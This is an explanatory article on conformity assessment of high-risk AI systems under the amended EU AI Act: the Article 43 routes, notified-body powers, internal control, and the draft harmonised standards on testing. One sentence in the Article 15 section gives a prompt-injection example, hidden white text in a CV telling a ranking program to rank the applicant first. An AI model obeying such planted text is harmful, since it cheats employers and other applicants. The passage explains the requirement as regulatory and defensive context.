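# Conformity assessment of AI systems under the EU AI Act, and what shared test suites can show

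## What conformity assessment is and what the AI Act requires

Conformity assessment is the process of showing whether a product, process, service, system, person or body meets specified requirements. *Regulation (EC) No 765/2008* (2008), the EU law that governs accreditation and the CE mark, defines it in similar words. Lifts, toys and pacemakers go through some form of conformity assessment before anyone may sell them in the EU.

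The EU has extended conformity assessment to artificial intelligence. Its AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024 and was amended in July 2026 by *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The Act regulates AI by level of risk, and the European Commission's public overview page, *AI Act*, lists four levels: unacceptable, high, limited, and minimal or none. The Act bans practices at the unacceptable level, such as social scoring. High-risk systems are the ones subject to conformity assessment, and the provider must ensure that it happens. The provider is whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under their own name.

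Conformity assessment has a narrower meaning in the AI Act than in the 2008 regulation. Article 3 defines it as demonstrating whether a high-risk system fulfils the requirements of Chapter III, Section 2 (Articles 8 to 15), according to *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the amended Act. An AI system therefore conforms if it meets those requirements, even if it is a poor product or does the job no better than the clerk it replaces.

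### Testing, inspection, audit, certification and accreditation

The European Union's 2008 regulation lists calibration, testing, certification and inspection as the work of conformity assessment bodies but does not define them. A bicycle helmet can illustrate how the main activities differ.

Testing means measuring a property by a set procedure. A laboratory drops the helmet onto a steel anvil from a fixed height and records the deceleration inside it. Inspection means examining the item, often with professional judgement. An inspector looks over the shell for cracks and decides whether the strap is sound. An audit examines how an organisation works. The auditor goes to the factory, reads the batch records and checks whether staff follow the company's written procedures. Certification is a formal statement by an outside body, based on work like this, that the helmet meets the requirements.

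Accreditation concerns the assessors. A national accreditation body attests that the laboratory is competent to run drop tests. Under the 2008 regulation, each member state appoints one accreditation body, which operates on a not-for-profit basis and may not offer the services it accredits others to provide. It must restrict, suspend or withdraw a laboratory's certificate if the laboratory is no longer competent. In the recitals to the original text, the European Union placed accreditation in the same overall system as conformity assessment and market surveillance.

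"Certified", "audited" and "tested" rest on different evidence, though people often use all three to mean that a system is fine. A test result shows how the system behaved on certain inputs. Audit findings are about how a company behaves, and a company with flawless procedures can still release a poor classifier.

### The EU product-safety model

The AI Act borrows its structure from EU product law. Legislators write the essential requirements in general terms, and European standards organisations supply the technical detail. The manufacturer assesses the product, for some products together with a notified body, which is an organisation that a member state has designated to carry out third-party assessments. The manufacturer then signs an EU declaration of conformity and affixes the CE mark. National market surveillance authorities check products once they are on the market. They can demand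 proof of conformity, and products that do not conform may have to be taken off the market.

Harmonised standards supply the detail. These are European standards that a standards organisation writes at the Commission's request and that the Commission cites in the EU's Official Journal. Their use is voluntary, as the European Parliament (2025) noted in a resolution. Providers have an incentive to follow them because of the presumption of conformity, under which the law presumes that a product following a harmonised standard meets the requirements that standard covers. A provider that does not follow one must show compliance by other means. Article 17 of the AI Act requires it to set out those means in its quality management system, the documented procedures by which it designs, tests, changes and monitors its systems.

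The presumption of conformity determines who has to prove what to an authority, and it applies only to the requirements the standard covers. If a standard covers accuracy but not human oversight, following it creates no presumption about human oversight. An authority can also rebut the presumption with evidence that the product falls short. As evidence of safety, the presumption is therefore only about as good as the standard behind it.

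The CE mark is the manufacturer's own declaration, although many shoppers take it for a seal of official approval. Under the European Union's 2008 regulation, only the manufacturer or its authorised representative may affix the mark, and affixing it makes the manufacturer responsible for the product's conformity with every applicable requirement of the laws that provide for the mark. The AI Act applies the same approach to providers of high-risk AI systems, who put the mark on the system or, where that is impossible, on its packaging or documentation.

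The framework is under revision. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) described three Commission reviews under the label "European product act", covering standardisation, the general product framework and market surveillance. EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026) reported that the Commission proposed a new Standardisation Regulation in October, which would allow interim documents to support conformity while a full standard is being prepared. The Commission estimates that its measures would cut the average time to develop a standard from six years to four. Parliament and Council have yet to adopt the proposal. Four years would still be twice as long as the AI Act originally allowed between its entry into force and the start of its high-risk duties.

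### How a system becomes high-risk, and from when

A system can become high-risk through the product it belongs to or through the use that people make of it.

Under the product route in Article 6(1), an AI system is high-risk if it is a safety component of a product covered by one of the EU product laws listed in Annex I, or is itself such a product, and if that law also requires a third-party conformity assessment of the product. The Commission's example is an AI application in robot-assisted surgery. The 2026 amendment narrowed this route. Systems that serve only user assistance, performance optimisation, service efficiency, automation, convenience or non-safety quality control no longer count as safety components, unless their failure would endanger health and safety. For example, software that chooses which lift car to send, to shorten the wait, would normally not count as a safety component,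 whereas software that decides whether the doors may close on a passenger would. The amendment also moved machinery to a separate part of Annex I, so that AI requirements for machines will come through machinery law.

Annex III lists sensitive uses that make an AI system high-risk. The European Commission gives CV-sorting software, the scoring of exams, credit scoring and remote biometric identification as examples. A system with a listed use is exempt if its provider concludes that it poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The provider must document that assessment before the system goes on the market and register the system. The exemption does not apply to any Annex III system that profiles people.

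The requirements apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027 and to Annex I systems from 2 August 2028. Many guides still give the earlier general date of 2 August 2026, which legislators moved because standards, guidance and national authorities were all late.

The Act applies to systems already on the market only if their design changes significantly after the relevant date. The European Union's 2026 amendment clarifies that once one unit has been sold, the whole model counts as already on the market. A company that lawfully sells one copy of a diagnostic program in June 2028 can therefore keep selling that program without a conformity assessment under the AI Act, as long as it does not significantly change the design. Medical device law still applies to the program. Providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design has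 not changed.

### What Articles 9 to 15 require

Article 8 tells providers to meet the requirements in light of the system's intended purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art. The substance follows in seven articles, which in Osborne Clarke's copy of the amended text come to this:

- Article 9 (risk management): the provider identifies and reduces risks to health, safety and fundamental rights throughout the system's life, until the remaining risk is acceptable.
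- Article 10 (data): training, validation and testing data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors.
- Article 11 (technical documentation): before the system goes on the market, the provider draws up documents that demonstrate compliance, and keeps them current.
- Article 12 (record-keeping): the system must be able to log events automatically.
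- Article 13 (transparency): instructions tell the deployer, meaning the organisation that uses the system, what the system can do, how accurate it is and what may degrade it.
- Article 14 (human oversight): people must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output and stop it.
- Article 15 (accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity): the system must reach an appropriate level of each and hold it throughout its lifecycle.

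Most of these call for a document, a design feature or a process. Articles 9 and 15 are the two that lead to tests.

Article 9 requires testing to find the most suitable measures against risk and to make sure that the system performs consistently for its intended purpose and complies with the requirements. The provider may test at any point in development but must do so before the system reaches the market. Part of the testing may take place in real-world conditions. Paragraph 8 is the most exacting, requiring testing against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" appropriate to the intended purpose.

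For a program that sorts job applications, a metric might be the share of suitable candidates it rejects. The Act does not define a probabilistic threshold, but a natural reading would be something like "at most five in a hundred, with 95 per cent confidence". Fixing the metric and the threshold before testing prevents the provider from looking at the results and then choosing a measure on which the program did well. The provider still has a good deal of discretion, because Article 9 sets no number. The threshold has to suit the intended purpose, which Article 3 defines as the use the provider specifies in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. A provider that describes the purpose narrowly has less to test, although Article 9 also obliges it to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse.

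Article 15 names three qualities to measure. Accuracy is how often the program gets the answer right. Robustness is how well it copes with errors and faults, such as a badly scanned CV. Cybersecurity is how well it resists deliberate attacks, such as an applicant hiding white text on a white page that instructs the program to rank them first. The article also lists attacks such as poisoning training data and designing inputs to make a model err. Under the 2026 amendment, a system that satisfies the EU's separate cybersecurity law for digital products, under the conditions of that law, counts as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15.

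Article 15 requires only "an appropriate level" of accuracy. Providers must declare the level and the metrics in the instructions for use, so deployers can at least see them. Article 15(2) requires the Commission to encourage, "as appropriate", the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, working with bodies such as metrology and benchmarking authorities. It does not require the Commission to produce a benchmark, and Article 15 does not require providers to run one. Two providers of rival recruitment programs could each test against their own thresholds, on their own data, and declare figures that employers could not sensibly compare.

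### Test vectors, scripts, suites and interfaces

Standardised tests are the usual remedy for that problem, and they come with a small vocabulary. The recruitment program will serve again.

A test vector is one fixed input together with the output, or the property of the output, that counts as correct. One vector might be a particular CV and job advertisement with the answer "shortlist". Another might be a pair of CVs that differ only in the applicant's name, with the requirement that both receive the same score. The second kind is useful when nobody can say what the right score is.

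A test script is a set of written or executable instructions that fixes the inputs, steps, scoring and pass mark. The instructions might be to submit 2,000 such pairs in random order, count the pairs whose scores differ by more than one point, and fail the program if there are more than 20. These numbers are invented, but a script needs numbers like these because without them two testers could run the same vectors and reach different verdicts.

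A shared test suite is a set of tests that testers apply in the same form to many providers' systems. It is mainly appealing because it makes results comparable. The test interface is the technical connection through which a tester sends inputs to the system and reads its outputs or internal data. A narrow interface might only accept a CV and return a score. A wider one might also expose logs or the intermediate values used to compute the score, which a tester could use to investigate why two matching CVs received different scores.

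Suppose an outside tester runs every script in a shared suite on the recruitment program, the program clears every pass mark, and the provider puts the result in its technical documentation. The tester has observed a finite number of outputs, using inputs and a connection setup that people chose. The employer who buys the program wants to know how it will treat next year's applicants, so what can we infer about a system from a pass?

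## Who assesses which system, and what they may test

In that example, the provider invited the outside tester. EU law does not require the provider of a recruitment program to let anyone else test it before sale, and the same is true for most of the sensitive uses in Annex III. Article 43 of the AI Act determines who assesses which system. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) presents the article as a decision procedure and shows which assessment procedure it requires or allows for each kind of regulated product. All four work for the German Accreditation Body, but the views are their own. They analysed the Act before the July 2026 amendment, which addressed some of their criticisms but not others.

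### The routes through Article 43

The route depends on what made the system high-risk.

Biometric systems have their own rule. They include systems for remote identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd, for emotion recognition, and for sorting people into groups by their biometric data. A provider that has applied harmonised standards in full may either assess its own system through internal control under Annex VI or involve a notified body under Annex VII. Common specifications, which are technical rules that the Commission can adopt where standards are lacking, count in the same way. If there are no standards yet, or the provider has applied only part of them, it must use Annex VII. Jacobs and colleagues mention exceptions for systems used by law enforcement, immigration or asylum authorities.

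An outside check on face identification is therefore compulsory while standards are missing, but once they exist it becomes optional for any provider that follows them. Two identical systems could go through different procedures because one developer followed the standard throughout and the other departed from it on a single point.

For every other use in Annex III, including education, employment and law enforcement, the provider must use internal control. A maker of exam-scoring software could hire an independent laboratory, but the assessment would still be the maker's own. Under Article 43(6), the Commission can extend Annex VII, or parts of it, to these uses without new legislation, after considering how well internal control prevents harm and whether notified bodies have the capacity.

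For products under Section A of Annex I, such as toys, lifts and medical devices, the provider follows the procedure in the product's own law. That assessment then includes the requirements of Articles 8 to 15 and parts of Annex VII. Some systems fall under both a product law and Annex III. For instance, software that decides which emergency patient a doctor sees first may be both a medical device and a use listed in Annex III. The 2026 amendment to the Act clarifies that the provider follows the product law's procedure in such cases.

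Section B of Annex I covers vehicles, aircraft and, since July, machinery. Article 43 does not apply to these products. Separate AI requirements are to be added to each sector's law.

Article 46 lets a market surveillance authority temporarily allow a particular system onto its national market before the assessment is finished, for exceptional reasons such as public security or the protection of life. The authority may do this only if it concludes that the system meets the requirements. In urgent cases the police may start using a system first and request permission afterwards. If the authority refuses, they must stop using the system at once and discard its outputs.

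A system that has passed must go through the procedure again after a substantial modification, meaning a change that was not foreseen in the first assessment and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. For systems that keep learning in use, changes that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation do not count as substantial modifications, so the provider can cover many future changes in the first assessment.

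### What a notified body may do under Annex VII

A notified body working under Annex VII examines both the company and the system. The July amendment did not change the annex's wording.

The provider starts the assessment by applying to a notified body with the technical documentation of every system that its quality management system (QMS) covers. It must also declare in writing that it has not lodged the same application with another notified body, which stops it from applying to several at once and choosing the most favourable decision. It can still apply to another body after a refusal, but a body that refuses a certificate must inform the others.

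Under point 3, the notified body decides whether the provider's quality management system (QMS) satisfies Article 17. The provider must report any planned change to the QMS, and the body then decides whether its approval still holds.

Under point 4.3, the body examines the system's technical documentation. Annex IV requires this to include the testing procedures, the main characteristics of the test data, the metrics, the test logs, and test reports dated and signed by the responsible people. Where its task requires it, the body also gets full access to the training, validation and testing data sets. This access may be through an API, a connection over which one program sends requests to another. In the data, the body can find things that a report may leave out, for instance that half of the test CVs also appear in the training data.

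Under point 4.4 of Annex VII, the notified body may ask for more evidence or require the provider to run further tests. If the provider's tests do not satisfy it, the body "shall itself directly carry out adequate tests, as appropriate". A body that finds the provider's reports convincing can therefore issue a certificate without running any tests of its own. Annex VII does not specify a test suite, sample size or pass mark, so the body may run a shared suite, write its own tests or do some of each.

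Point 4.5 covers access to the model itself, including its parameters, which are the numbers a system learns in training and uses to compute its outputs. This access must be necessary for the assessment, and it remains subject to intellectual property and trade secret law. The body must first have exhausted all other reasonable means of verifying conformity, found them insufficient, and given reasons for its request. A tester who suspects a hidden flaw must therefore try to expose it without this access first, and people disagree about whether that is enough in practice.

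Under point 4.6, the body issues a certificate if the system conforms and otherwise refuses, giving detailed reasons. A certificate lasts at most four years for Annex III systems and five for Annex I systems, and can be renewed after a reassessment. If the system fails because of its training data, the provider must retrain it before applying again, and the body must explain what was wrong with the data. For a large model, retraining can cost far more than fixing a bug. The provider of a certified system must tell the body about any change that could affect the system's compliance or intended purpose. The body then decides whether the change requires a new assessment or only a supplement to the certificate (point 4.7).

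Under point 5, the notified body carries out periodic audits after the system has gone on sale to make sure that the provider follows the approved QMS. The annex does not specify how often these audits must take place. The body may enter the premises where staff design, develop and test the systems, and during audits it may run additional tests on systems that already have a certificate. If it finds that a system no longer meets the requirements, it must suspend, restrict or withdraw the certificate, unless the provider corrects the fault in time.

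### Internal control under Annex VI

Under Annex VI, the provider verifies that its quality management system complies with Article 17. It examines its own technical documentation to assess whether the AI system meets the requirements. It also verifies that its design and development process and its plan for monitoring the AI system in use match the documentation.

The requirements, including testing under Article 9, are the same on both routes. But Annex VI doesn't require a new test during the assessment, so the provider can rely on reports its own staff wrote. No outsider checks the data, orders more tests, examines the model or returns later to see whether the provider follows its procedures. Jacobs and colleagues point out that even the provider's own check of the QMS happens only once, which they consider inconclusive because the system may change.

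An authority can demand the documentation later, but the public sees much less. Providers of most Annex III systems must register them in an EU database and upload the instructions for use, a copy of the declaration of conformity and a description of the system's intended purpose. They do not have to upload test reports.

### What July 2026 changed for products

EU product laws mostly take their conformity assessment procedures from eight modules, lettered A to H, in a 2008 decision. Under Module A, the manufacturer alone assesses the product. Under Module B, a notified body examines the design, usually with a specimen, and under Module C the manufacturer then declares that its products match the approved type. Module H relies on an approved quality system for design and production. The medical device laws have their own procedures.

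Jacobs and colleagues tabulated which procedures are permitted for each product category in Annex I Section A. A category often has several permitted procedures, and each of the eight modules was available for at least some products. H1, the variant closest to Annex VII, was available only rarely, for instance for lifts and cableways. Several of the others, including B, C, F and G, do not require an audit of a quality management system.

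That mattered because the original Article 43(3) added only the technical parts of Annex VII to product assessments, which cover access to data, further tests, access to the model, and retraining. If the product law did not require an audit of the company's quality management system, the AI Act did not add one. A notified body might therefore examine a learning system closely at the time of assessment but have no say in how the company managed it afterwards.

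In 2025 the Commission proposed to require the QMS audit for all these products but delete the technical parts. Jacobs and colleagues observed that this would have reversed the weakness, because under Module H a notified body could have approved an AI product by auditing the company, without any compulsory test or inspection of the AI system. They argued for requiring both the audit and the technical parts. Parliament and Council adopted both, and added the continuing surveillance in point 5.

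| Version of Article 43(3) | Audit of the QMS | Access to data and model, further tests |
|---|---|---|
| Original text (2024) | Only if the product law requires it | Required by the AI Act |
| Commission proposal (2025) | Required by the AI Act | Only if the product law requires them |
| Adopted text (July 2026) | Required by the AI Act, with surveillance | Required by the AI Act |

"Required" here means that Annex VII's rules apply. As with biometric systems, these rules let a notified body decide how much data it needs to see and whether the provider's tests are good enough. The adopted list leaves out Annex VII's paragraphs on issuing certificates and on later changes, which each product law presumably still governs.

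Certain product laws, such as those on toys and some watercraft, still let manufacturers avoid a notified body if they have applied harmonised standards to every relevant requirement. If the product contains high-risk AI, the manufacturer must also have applied harmonised standards or common specifications covering all the AI requirements. The option is therefore unavailable if neither a harmonised standard nor a common specification covers one of those AI requirements.

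The original text left some doubt about whether such products were high-risk. Article 6(1) covers only products that must undergo third-party assessment, and a manufacturer that can opt out is not strictly obliged to have its product assessed this way. Jacobs and colleagues argued that the products must count as high-risk, since the opt-out clause would otherwise have no purpose. The amended Article 43(3) appears to confirm their reading. Under it, classifying a product as high-risk does not affect the manufacturer's choice of procedure, including any option to rely on standards.

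The scope of these assessments may shrink. By 2 August 2027 the Commission must specify cases where a product law already gives equal or better protection, so that particular AI Act requirements need not apply in full. The amendment forbids lowering the overall level of protection. Until the Commission acts, a maker of medical software cannot be sure which of Articles 9 to 15 its notified body will check under the AI Act.

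For machinery, the Commission must add the AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation so that they apply by 2 August 2028. They must reflect Articles 8 to 15 of the AI Act and its rules on quality management, logs, monitoring and incident reporting. Article 43 and Annex VII are not among the provisions they must reflect, so the assessor of an AI-controlled press will have the powers that machinery law provides. That law already requires third-party assessment where a machine relies on self-evolving, machine-learning behaviour for a safety function.

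Systems already on the market are exempt from these requirements until their design changes significantly. The Act words this condition differently from the one for repeating an assessment, which applies when an assessed system undergoes a "substantial modification".

### Assessments under the AI Office

A provider that needs a third-party assessment normally applies to a notified body of its choice. Article 75(1e), also new in July, instead puts the AI Office, part of the Commission, in charge of certain assessments before the systems reach the market. This applies to systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model (one that can serve many different tasks) and systems that form part of a very large online platform or search engine.

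The provision applies only where Article 43 requires a third-party assessment. For systems built on a company's own model, it also excludes Annex I products. Among Annex III uses, only biometrics can require a notified body, so most cases will probably be biometric. An example would be an emotion-recognition service that a large AI company builds on its own model.

The Commission must entrust the tests to notified bodies, which act on its behalf, so the AI Office will not have to run them itself. The Commission can immediately withdraw the work from a body that does it inadequately. The provider applies to the Commission but pays the notified body directly. These providers therefore seem to lose the right to pick their own assessor, although they may still get the company they would have picked.

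### Who may act as a notified body, and how many there are

Accreditation is the preferred way for a company to demonstrate the competence needed to become a notified body. The association of Europe's national accreditation bodies recommends ISO/IEC 17065, the standard for organisations that certify products, as the basis for Annex VII work. According to Jacobs and colleagues, it chose this standard because Annex VII involves the technical documentation as well as an audit of the QMS. The national authority must then designate the company and notify the Commission and the other member states. A body may carry out these assessments only after this notification, according to *Notification*, a guidance page from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur.

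Each body is designated for a particular scope, which the new Annex XIV expresses in codes. Eleven codes refer to the product laws in Section A of Annex I, and three to biometric systems: remote identification, categorisation and emotion recognition. Eight more describe the technology, with separate codes for structured data, sound, text, images and generative AI, among others. A body needs the right combination of codes for the system it assesses, so one designated only for lifts and structured data should not certify a face-recognition system. The last code covers "other emerging AI technologies not covered by other codes, including Agentic AI". Competence to assess agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, therefore falls under a residual category. The Commission can add, remove or move codes as the technology changes.

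Notified bodies that already assess products under Section A may, in the interim, also assess high-risk AI in those products if their existing designation included a check against certain requirements of the AI Act for notified bodies. They must apply for designation under the Act by 28 January 2028. The recitals describe this interim power as lasting 18 months from 27 July 2026. On that reading, it ends about six months before the requirements for products begin to apply in August 2028, and the article does not specify what happens to a body whose application is still pending. To speed up the process, the amendment provides for a single application where the product law has such a procedure.

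BSI (2026), the British standards and certification group, objected to this reliance on existing designations when it was still a proposal. The proposed text referred to the general requirements for notified bodies in Article 31, but not to Annex VII, point 4.4, which requires a notified body to be able to run adequate tests itself. The adopted Article 29(4) still refers only to Article 31. An organisation could be excellent at auditing infusion pump makers but have no staff who can write a robustness test for an image classifier. The technology codes should catch some of these cases if national authorities apply them strictly.

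The Commission's official list is the only reliable guide to how many notified bodies there are under the AI Act. Company announcements can mislead because accreditation comes before notification. In March 2026, for example, DEKRA's *Standards for Trustworthy and Compliant AI* (2026) presented the German testing company as the first certification body accredited for biometric systems under the Act, but that did not yet make it a notified body.

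There are signs that designation will start late. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* reports that most member states were behind schedule a week before the 2 August 2025 deadline for naming national authorities, and a company cannot get a designation until the authority exists. Team-NB, the association of medical-device notified bodies, thought after the political agreement that preceded the amendment that designation procedures might be able to start in early 2027. That would leave less than two years for both designating the bodies and assessing the devices. Team-NB's members have an interest in longer deadlines, but the legislators also gave late national authorities as a reason for the postponement.

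### Three systems from start to finish

Suppose the provider of the recruitment program is a small firm in Ghent that wants to start selling in January 2028. Recruitment is an Annex III use, and the program profiles applicants, so it does not qualify for the exemption for low-risk systems. Under Article 43, the firm must therefore use the internal control procedure. It runs the tests required by Article 9, perhaps including the paired CVs with different names, and files the signed reports. Someone at the firm then checks the QMS, checks the documentation against Articles 8 to 15, and compares the documentation with how the team built the program and plans to monitor it.

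If the program passes the assessment, the firm signs the declaration of conformity under its sole responsibility and must keep it for ten years. It also puts a CE mark on the program and registers it. If a notified body is responsible for an assessment, its identification number follows the mark, so an employer who sees a CE mark without a number can tell that no notified body was responsible. In 2029 the firm replaces the language model inside the program. If this change was not foreseen in the original assessment and affects compliance, the firm has to assess the program again. The firm also makes the initial judgement about whether the change requires a new assessment.

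The second provider sells cameras that pick out banned supporters at the gates of a football stadium. (This example assumes that data protection law allows this.) The system compares every face with a reference database without the person doing anything, so it counts as remote biometric identification. The provider has followed a harmonised standard on accuracy but used its own approach to human oversight, so it cannot use internal control. It needs a notified body whose codes cover both remote identification and the processing of images.

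The body reads the test reports and notices that nearly all the test photographs were taken in daylight, while most matches are played in the evening. It tells the provider, under point 4.4, to test under floodlights. The provider submits 300 photographs. The body finds this too few and runs its own test through the provider's API. In that test, false matches among darker-skinned women are ten times as frequent as in the original report. The body then examines the training data under point 4.3 and finds hardly any photographs of darker-skinned women in poor light. It never needs the model's parameters. It refuses the certificate and explains what the data lack, and the provider has to retrain the system and apply again.

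The figures are invented, but Annex VII permits each step. The second attempt succeeds, and the body issues a certificate valid for four years. The body's number goes next to the CE mark, and a copy of the certificate goes into the EU database. The body returns for audits and may repeat the floodlight test. If the provider had applied standards in full on every point, it could have chosen Annex VI. The problem would then have been found before the first match only if the provider's own staff had thought to test at night.

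The last example is software that looks for signs of stroke on brain scans. Medical device law sorts devices into classes by intended purpose and risk, and we assume this one is in a class that needs a notified body. That makes it high-risk under the AI Act. The company applies to a notified body for medical devices that is also competent to assess AI. The body follows the medical device procedure and checks the AI requirements as part of it, applying Annex VII's rules on data, further tests and the model. It might ask, for instance, how the software performs on scanners from a manufacturer not represented in the training data. The company can include the AI Act's quality management rules in its QMS for medical devices. At the end it signs one declaration for both laws.

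Suppose a company writes similar software to order for a single patient. Medical device law exempts custom-made devices from third-party assessment, except for implants in the highest risk class. Jacobs and colleagues point out that, without compulsory third-party assessment, the AI Act's product route does not classify the software as high-risk. The company then needs no notified body and does not have to comply with Articles 8 to 15, even if a wrong diagnosis could kill the patient. Medical device law protects the patient in other ways, but these were not designed with AI in mind. Diagnostic software for one person is presumably rare today, but Jacobs and colleagues see the growth of personalised medicine as a reason to take the gap seriously, and they call for an urgent correction. The three paragraphs that the July amendment added to Article 6, on safety components and on products such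 as radio equipment, do not close the gap.

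## What the European standards say about testing

Article 9 of the AI Act lets the provider choose its own metrics and thresholds, and Annex VII lets the notified body choose its own tests. Harmonised standards are the obvious way to settle those choices for everyone. In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two of the EU's recognised standards organisations, to write standards for high-risk AI, and it revised the request in 2025. Their Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21) drafts them. By October 2026 the Commission had cited its first AI Act standard in the Official Journal, and that standard covers how a company manages its work.

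### Where the standards stand

The cited standard, EN 18286:2026, covers quality management systems. CEN-CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026 and its citation took effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's tracker entry, *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. Seven others were still drafts (marked "prEN") on 10 July, when Danish Standards, which runs the committee's secretariat, listed the stage each had reached in *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026).

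| Subject | Number | Stage in July 2026 | What it fixes about testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286 | Approved, then cited in October | Procedures only |
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | Public consultation to 30 July | Probably procedures only |
| Trustworthiness, part 1: logging | prEN 18229-1 | Public consultation to 20 August | Probably little |
| Data quality and governance | prEN 18284 | With the Commission, consultation due in September | Probably checks on the provider's own data |
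| Bias | prEN 18283 | With the Commission, consultation due in September | Perhaps metrics |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | Public consultation to 30 July | Perhaps kinds of attack to try |
| Computer vision | prEN 18281 | Consultation over, new vote to come | Perhaps metrics and test methods |
| Taxonomy | prEN 18288 | Public consultation to 16 July | Probably nothing |

After a consultation, the committee works through the comments and holds another vote, and the Commission reviews the result before citing it. A draft that was still open for comment in August is therefore unlikely to provide a presumption of conformity before 2027.

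Only the first answer in the last column is based on a final text. The others are predictions based on each draft's subject and the article of the Act it supports, and the committee can still change the drafts' wording.

### The quality management standard

EN 18286 sets requirements for "the definition, implementation and maintenance of a quality management system", according to the scope statement in StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). It is meant mainly for providers of high-risk systems and applies to every sector. The clause headings in the public draft, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286*, also concern management, including strategy for regulatory compliance, documented information, quality policy, and roles and responsibilities. When the standard passed its vote, CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) described it as turning legal requirements into "practical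 processes which can be verified".

Article 17 requires the QMS to include procedures for testing and validating the system before, during and after development, and to state how often these must be carried out. The recruitment firm in Ghent must therefore have a written testing procedure, and an auditor can ask who approved it and whether staff followed it. The firm still decides whether to test 200 pairs of CVs or 20,000, and how many mismatches to tolerate.

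Following EN 18286 should give the firm a presumption of conformity with Article 17, as Smith expected in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* when the standard was a draft. It gives no presumption about accuracy or robustness. It also does not let a maker of face-recognition cameras avoid a notified body, because Article 43 makes that option depend on standards for the requirements in Articles 8 to 15.

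### What the drafts may contain

According to Danish Standards, the standards together should help organisations "work systematically with" risk management, cybersecurity, data sets and other areas. This sounds more like a set of procedures than a test that AI systems must pass.

Article 9 requires thresholds appropriate to the intended purpose, and no single threshold suits both exam scoring and lift doors. A risk management standard for all sectors therefore probably cannot set thresholds, but it can tell providers how to choose and justify them. The data standard faces a similar limit. Article 10 requires data that are sufficiently representative, but the population they should represent differs between systems, so a common data set would be of little use.

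A bias standard could go further by defining metrics, such as the difference between two groups in the share of suitable applicants a program rejects. This would at least make two providers' figures comparable, even if the standard set no limit. A cybersecurity standard could list attacks that every tester must try. The computer vision draft, which would not help with testing a program that reads CVs, is the most likely to fix a test method, because it deals with one family of tasks for which researchers already have accepted measures.

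None of the eight titles in the July list mentions accuracy or robustness, the two qualities in Article 15 that most clearly need to be measured. The trustworthiness framework has a "part 1", so there will presumably be at least one more part.

In February 2026 the European Commission described its criteria for a good standard to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. A standard should be clear enough to "leave no room for arbitrary choices". Its tests should be reproducible and should let a provider demonstrate compliance in an objectively verifiable way. Its requirements should concern the product's design and properties, not the company's competence or resources.

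A standard that lets each provider pick its own metric and pass mark fits these criteria poorly. About a dozen officials applied the criteria to all the drafts in February 2025 and found problems, mainly with how detailed the technical requirements were. The Commission did not say whether there was too much detail or too little, but given the criteria, too little seems more likely. EN 18286 passed even though it is about companies, presumably because Article 17 requires a management system.

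### International standards for testing AI

JTC 21 could borrow from the worldwide standards organisations ISO and IEC, which already have a series on testing AI. The series overview, *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI* (ISO/IEC TS 42119-2, 2025), adapts an older series on software testing, ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119, to AI systems.

In this method, testers first identify what could go wrong with the system and use those risks to select the types of test. These include ordinary software tests and two groups specific to AI, one for data quality and one for the model. The testers then choose a technique for designing the tests and a coverage measure, which is the share of testable items that the tests cover. Finally, they document the work using the templates from the older series.

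Suppose the Ghent firm follows this method. It identifies the risk that an applicant's name affects the score, and chooses a model test with paired CVs. To measure coverage, it might count how many of the languages common among applicants are represented in the names. A data test would also be sensible. TS 42119-2 notes in its definitions that "ground truth", the answer recorded as correct for a test item, need not correspond to reality. If the firm uses past hiring decisions as the correct answers, a program can score well by reproducing any prejudice in those decisions.

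Two firms that use the method carefully will test in a similar way and keep similar records, which helps an auditor who has to follow what a firm did. The similarity helps an employer comparing two products much less, because the firms may still use different names, different numbers of pairs and different pass marks.

Three further parts of the series cover other ground:

- Part 3 gives guidance on verification and validation.
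- Part 7 covers red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave.
- Part 8 covers systems that generate text in reply to written prompts, and is to include requirements as well as guidance.

Following an ISO document does not by itself give a presumption of conformity under the AI Act. The Commission rejected ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems, as a basis for Article 17 because it found that the standard and the Act define risk in fundamentally different ways. Tantar, who leads the JTC 21 working group on risk and quality management, made a related criticism in *Conformity Assessment for High-Risk AI system providers* (2026), noting that existing international work lacked a perspective centred on the product and on health, safety and fundamental rights. The same difficulty could arise with TS 42119-2. A method that derives its tests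 from a list of risks will produce different tests if the list includes risks to the company's business but omits risks to the applicant.

### The technical report on conformity assessment

In December 2024, JTC 21 published CEN/CLC/TR 17894, *Artificial Intelligence* (CEN-CENELEC, 2024), which reviews existing methods of conformity assessment and looks for gaps. It is a technical report, so a provider cannot conform to it as it would to a standard. It relies on the text of the AI Act as it stood in February 2024, so many of its article and annex numbers are out of date.

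The report sorts the relevant standards into five levels. The bottom level contains the rules for accreditation bodies, and the top level contains the requirements for the thing being assessed. The levels in between contain the rules for laboratories and certifiers, such as ISO/IEC 17025 for testing. These middle levels are well developed, so a laboratory can already show that it is competent to run tests, keep records and report results. The standards missing for AI are mostly at the top level, where a document would have to state what result the system must achieve.

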